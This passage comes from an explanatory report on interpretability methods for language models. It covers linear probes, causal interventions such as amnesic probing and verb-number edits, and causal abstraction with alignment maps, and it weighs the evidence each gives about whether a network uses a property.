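Braun then fitted linear probes at every layer and tested whether their accuracy varied with depth more than surface differences alone would explain. One of four tests seemed to indicate contamination, with a p-value of 0.0075, but the p-value rose to 0.0745 after allowing for uncertainty in the estimated effect of surface differences. The apparent signal also came from the model that had seen the questions 7 times, rather than the one that had seen them 50 times. These results show that little of a probe's success may remain once the two sets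 of texts are alike. The models may still have kept some trace of the questions, since the test can miss small effects.

Where a probe reads the vectors also matters for matching. If it reads them after the answer to a question, it may detect that the answer is easy for the model rather than that the model has seen the question. Braun therefore requires the main test to use vectors computed before the answer appears.

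Researchers can randomly choose which questions enter a training set, but not which words are nouns, so to test a probe for grammar they have to find or write matched sentences. In "She ate the cake with the wrong fork", the phrase starting at "with" describes the eating, while in "She ate the cake with the wrong icing" it describes the cake. The two words on each side of "with" are the same in both sentences, so a probe on the vector for "with" that used only information about those four neighbours would give both the same answer. If the probe did much better than chance on many such pairs, that would count against an explanation based on immediate neighbours, although the vector might still contain enough information about the third word after "with" to distinguish cutlery from food.

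## Can interventions show that the network uses what the probe found?

Matched examples can show that a probe responds to the property itself, but the network may still not use that property for its original task. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the property inside the network. She runs the network up to the layer she is studying, edits the vector there to change the property and as little else as possible, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. If the output changes to match the new value, the later layers respond to the property. Nanda and colleagues did this when they flipped discs in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

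The hard part of an intervention is keeping everything else the same. A representation has no labeled component for tense or part of speech, so researchers usually use a probe to decide which part of the vector to edit. Any mistake the probe makes carries over into the edit.

### Correcting the number of a verb

An early experiment of this kind concerned subject–verb agreement. In "The book near the lamps is old", the verb has to agree with "book", although "lamps" is closer. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained probes to predict the number of the main verb from the states of an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. In sentences where the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, probes on the second layer's hidden state were right 90% of the time on average, compared with only 62% where it favored the wrong form.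 The difference already appeared at the subject, before any misleading noun.

Giulianelli and colleagues therefore edited the model's states just after the subject. If E is the probe's error in predicting the correct number from a state h, the edited state is

h′ = h − 0.5 × ∂E/∂h.

This moves h a small step in the direction that makes the probe's prediction more accurate. They edited the hidden state and the memory cell in both layers, then ran the model on the rest of the sentence. The table shows how often the model preferred the correct verb form. The nonsense variants replace the original words with random words of the same grammatical type.

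| Test sentences | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 41 ordinary sentences | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| 369 nonsense variants | 70.7% | 75.6% |

The gain on ordinary sentences amounts to only about three sentences. The gain on the variants, about 18 sentences, is better evidence.

One example begins "An official estimate issued in 2003". Before the edit, the model gave the wrong form "suggest" a score of −5.70 and the correct "suggests" −5.75, where higher is more probable. After the edit, "suggest" fell to −6.44 and "suggests" rose to −5.69, while the scores for the words between the subject and the verb hardly changed. The edit also made probes more accurate at later words, so the model had carried the change forward.

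The improvement shows that the model's later computation responds to what the probe reads. Because the edit used the correct answer, the improvement does not mean that the model became better at grammar by itself. Giulianelli and colleagues did not compare the edit with an equally large one in a random direction, but a random edit would not be expected to favour the correct verb so consistently.

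### Amnesic probing

A researcher can also remove a property and see whether the network does worse without it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, using a procedure called iterative null-space projection:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses. If it uses a single direction w of length 1, the new vector is h − (w·h)w.
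3. Train another probe on the new vectors, remove its directions too, and repeat until a probe does at most one percentage point better than always giving the most common label.
4. Pass the final vectors to BERT's output layer and measure how well it predicts words.

For example, if w is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then w·h is 2 and the projected vector is h − 2w = (0.8, −0.6). Its product with w is zero, as it is for every projected vector, so the first probe gives them all the same output. Other directions may carry the same information, so the procedure must be repeated.

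Removing anything from a vector can lower the network's accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In a second control, they attached the correct label for the removed property to each stripped vector and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, they conclude that losing the property is enough to explain the drop.

The next table gives results when the word to be predicted is visible in the input. In this setting, BERT predicts about 94% of words correctly before any information is removed.

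| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
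| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes predict the starts and ends of phrases far better than the baseline, yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information did much more damage than removing random directions, mainly to the prediction of grammatical words. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing the 12 part-of-speech tags cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In one sentence, it replaced "and" with "rotate".

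The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer and to visible words. When BERT predicted hidden words, which is closer to its training task, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Removing random directions instead lowered it to 57.5% and 57.3%, respectively. Elazar and colleagues also found a larger effect when they removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers, so BERT may use this information earlier and rely on it little by the last layer.

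The study's conclusion that dependency labels are important for word prediction has weaker support. Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of the vector, and removing random directions harmed prediction nearly as much. With hidden words, both kinds of removal left the same accuracy, 4.67%, which by the study's own rule is no evidence that the network uses the labels.

Elazar and colleagues report that, across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. This result depends on using raw accuracy. Named entities then look like the easiest property, although the probe is only 7 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Ranking the properties by the probe's lead over that baseline gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the drop in word accuracy. Six properties are too few to establish whether the two are related, and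 removing a property with many labels deletes more directions, which enlarges the drop. The phrase boundaries are therefore better evidence than the correlation that a probe can succeed on a property the network barely uses.

### Extractable features and later learning

How easily a probe can extract a feature may still help predict whether a network will use it after fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task. A fine-tuned BERT may judge that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer" because both sentences contain the same words. Probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy, so the model could use a better feature than word overlap. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that which feature the model uses depends on how extractable the reliable feature is compared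 with a shortcut like word overlap, and on how many training examples contradict the shortcut.

Lovering and colleagues first tested this on a small LSTM that classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether a sequence contained a 2. In the original 200,000 training examples, the shortcut and the reliable feature always occurred together. They then replaced between 0% and 50% of the examples with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but lacked the reliable feature. They measured extractability by description length, using the online code. The shortcut's description length was about 0.4 kilobits.

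| Reliable feature | Description length (kilobits) |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 176 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 242 |
| The first number equals the last | 398 |

When the reliable feature was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors once 200 training sequences (0.1%) were counterexamples. When the reliable feature was that the first number equaled the last, the network kept relying on the shortcut even with a large share of counterexamples.

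Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned four language models, and an LSTM with GloVe vectors, on 20 sets of artificial English sentences. In one task, a model had to judge whether a verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. Relative extractability and the amount of counter-evidence again had statistically significant correlations with performance.

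This supports a link between probing and behaviour, but a different one from the link that amnesic probing tests. It concerns what a network learns to use in further training, and a network can already contain an extractable property that it ignores. Lovering and colleagues also let the whole network change while training the classifiers, so their measure differs from an ordinary probe's score. Description length measured how quickly the network could learn each feature alone, which is close to what the fine-tuning experiments then tested. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not established that the relationship is causal.

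*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same tendency in language models fine-tuned with rewards. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) points out that extractability is harder to define when a model learns only from examples in its prompt. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses description length to predict which features a learner will rely on with different amounts of training data.

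### Removing too much or too little

Amnesic probing assumes that the probe's directions encode the property and little else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this assumption can fail even when the property has its own part of the vector and a linear probe could reach perfect accuracy from that part alone.

In an invented example, each vector contains a number p that indicates an author's gender and a number m that indicates the author's profession. The network's original task is to predict the profession, and its prediction depends only on whether m is positive. Four kinds of vector are equally common.

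| Gender | Profession | (p, m) | After one round of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Woman | Lawyer | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Man | Lawyer | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Man | Nurse | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

A probe for gender that uses only p is always right, and the closest vectors lie at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that uses p + m is also always right, but every vector lies 1.41 from its boundary. Elazar and colleagues used a support vector machine, a linear probe trained to maximize the distance between the boundary and the closest vectors, which here results in p + m. The last column shows the result of removing that direction.

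The network now has to guess the profession for half of the vectors, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. In amnesic probing, this drop would count as a sign that the network uses gender, although it never did. Gender also remains readable from the other half of the vectors. A second round would remove p − m and leave nothing.

The second control would not reveal the mistake. If g is 1 for women and −1 for men, an output layer that receives g along with the stripped vector can use m + g, which is positive for every nurse and negative for every lawyer. Accuracy returns to 100% because the gender label replaces the information about profession that the removal destroyed. Comparing with random directions also helps little, because a few random directions in a large vector would seldom coincide with the correlated feature.

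Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. They trained classifiers on data in which a property never varied, so that the classifiers would not use it. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never". Removing this property should have had no effect, but the procedure eventually reduced the classifier to guessing unless negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the data used for removal. Two classifiers for tweets ended below 60% accuracy.

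Stopping the removal early did not avoid the damage. In an artificial task where sentence length was the unwanted property, Kumar and colleagues directly changed the length of the input sentences. By the time accuracy began to fall, changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the removal. The procedure had mixed length into the features that the classifier used.

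These results mainly cast doubt on findings that a network uses a property. The lack of effect for phrase boundaries is open to a different objection, that the removal may have been incomplete. In the exclusive-or example, a linear probe cannot detect the property, so the procedure removes nothing, and later layers could still compute the property from u and v. Elazar and colleagues observed a similar recovery. After they removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers scored only about 6 to 13 points lower than usual. They recommend treating the removed information as an approximation of the property.

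An edit can also produce vectors that the network never produces itself. If all nouns score 1 along some direction and all other words score −1, projection gives every word a score of 0. The later layers have never processed such a value, so their response may be weak evidence of how they normally work. Smaller edits reduce this risk. Giulianelli and colleagues checked their edited model on a small set of sentences and found no strong change in how well it predicted words overall, but the average could be normal even if the model behaved unusually at the verb.

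### When the map does the work

Another way to keep edits realistic is to copy the value from a different input. Suppose a language model has to continue "Anna and Ben met at the bar. Ben gave a book to". A researcher might propose that the model first works out whether the giver was mentioned first or second, and then names the other person. To test this, she takes the part of the representation that supposedly holds the giver's position from a sentence in which the giver was mentioned first, and copies it into the representation of the original sentence. If the proposal is right, the model should now answer "Ben".

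Causal abstraction makes this idea precise. It treats an algorithm as a description of a network if changes to the algorithm's variables match changes to the network's states. Since a variable need not occupy particular units, researchers train an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rearranges the representation. They apply φ to both representations, swap the chosen part and convert the result back:

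h′ = φ⁻¹(chosen part of φ(h from the other input), rest of φ(h)).

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of held-out swaps for which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Researchers usually restrict φ to linear functions, but the definition does not require this.

Without a restriction, the test can become trivial, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

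- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has some alignment map that makes it fit the network perfectly. Roughly, the map can act as a look-up table. Because every input has its own state, the states used in a swap determine which inputs they came from, so the map can send the result to a state that yields the answer the algorithm requires. Pimentel, a co-author, had earlier assumed that BERT gives each input a distinct state.

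The experiments go beyond the theorem, because they include networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models, on naming the recipient. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but with non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of every size perfectly. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map achieved a nearly perfect fit throughout training. Before the model began to learn the task, the map must have supplied much of the solution.

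Another task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors match, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, a small trained network seemed to no longer encode the individual comparisons by its third layer. With non-linear maps, this difference between layers disappeared, and even an untrained network reached over 80%.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and training may not find it. For a third proposed algorithm, which copied the first vector, all the maps stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to their maps' limited capacity. In the naming task, the learned map no longer worked well when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Testing on held-out names therefore reveals some false matches, much as testing on held-out words reveals when a probe has memorised labels for words.

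Linear maps are a more common safeguard. Their scores followed the Pythia model's own progress more closely, but they sometimes exceeded its accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may perform part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to read the closer match as support for linear encoding but say they can't justify the intuition formally. They advise researchers to use linear maps when they have reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. The dispute about probe capacity therefore applies to interventions too, and Sutter and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues (2024) had already applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal abstraction.

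### What a claim of representation requires

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal vector a representation, and this report has used the term that way so far. In philosophy, saying that a network represents a property usually explains something about its behaviour. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for this stronger claim. The network's internal states must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the states must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

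Harding illustrates the third criterion with a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might explain the error by saying that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an internal state can represent "verb" when the word is a noun. Harding proposes to test whether the model uses a property by removing it with the help of probes, and to test for misrepresentation by correcting the representation.

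Giulianelli and colleagues' experiment comes close to meeting all three criteria. Probes could read the verb's number from the model's states, and they often misread it when the model was about to choose the wrong verb. Correcting the states fixed some of those choices. Phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer meet the first criterion, but there is no evidence that they meet the second when the words are visible. The letter c that Ravichander and colleagues inserted at random carries information that the network does not need for the task.

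*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to comparing pairs. On its account, a variable represents whether two faces show the same expression because it carries that information, the network uses it to reach its answer, and a faulty version of the network can treat different faces as the same and give the wrong answer. Sutter and colleagues' results on that kind of task suggest that this account must also limit how researchers may match the variable to the network.

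*Use and usability* (2026) considers one such limit, counting information as usable only if a linear decoder can read it. Under this limit, a misrepresentation is a case that even the best linear decoder gets wrong. The paper adds that a readable format is not enough if the information never reaches the parts of the system that would act on it.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to information and use but drops the third criterion, misrepresentation, partly because a system can succeed at a narrow task with a mostly inaccurate representation. It also objects that tying the criteria to one task makes claims about representation less general. But tying them to a task lets a researcher say which behaviour an intervention should change.
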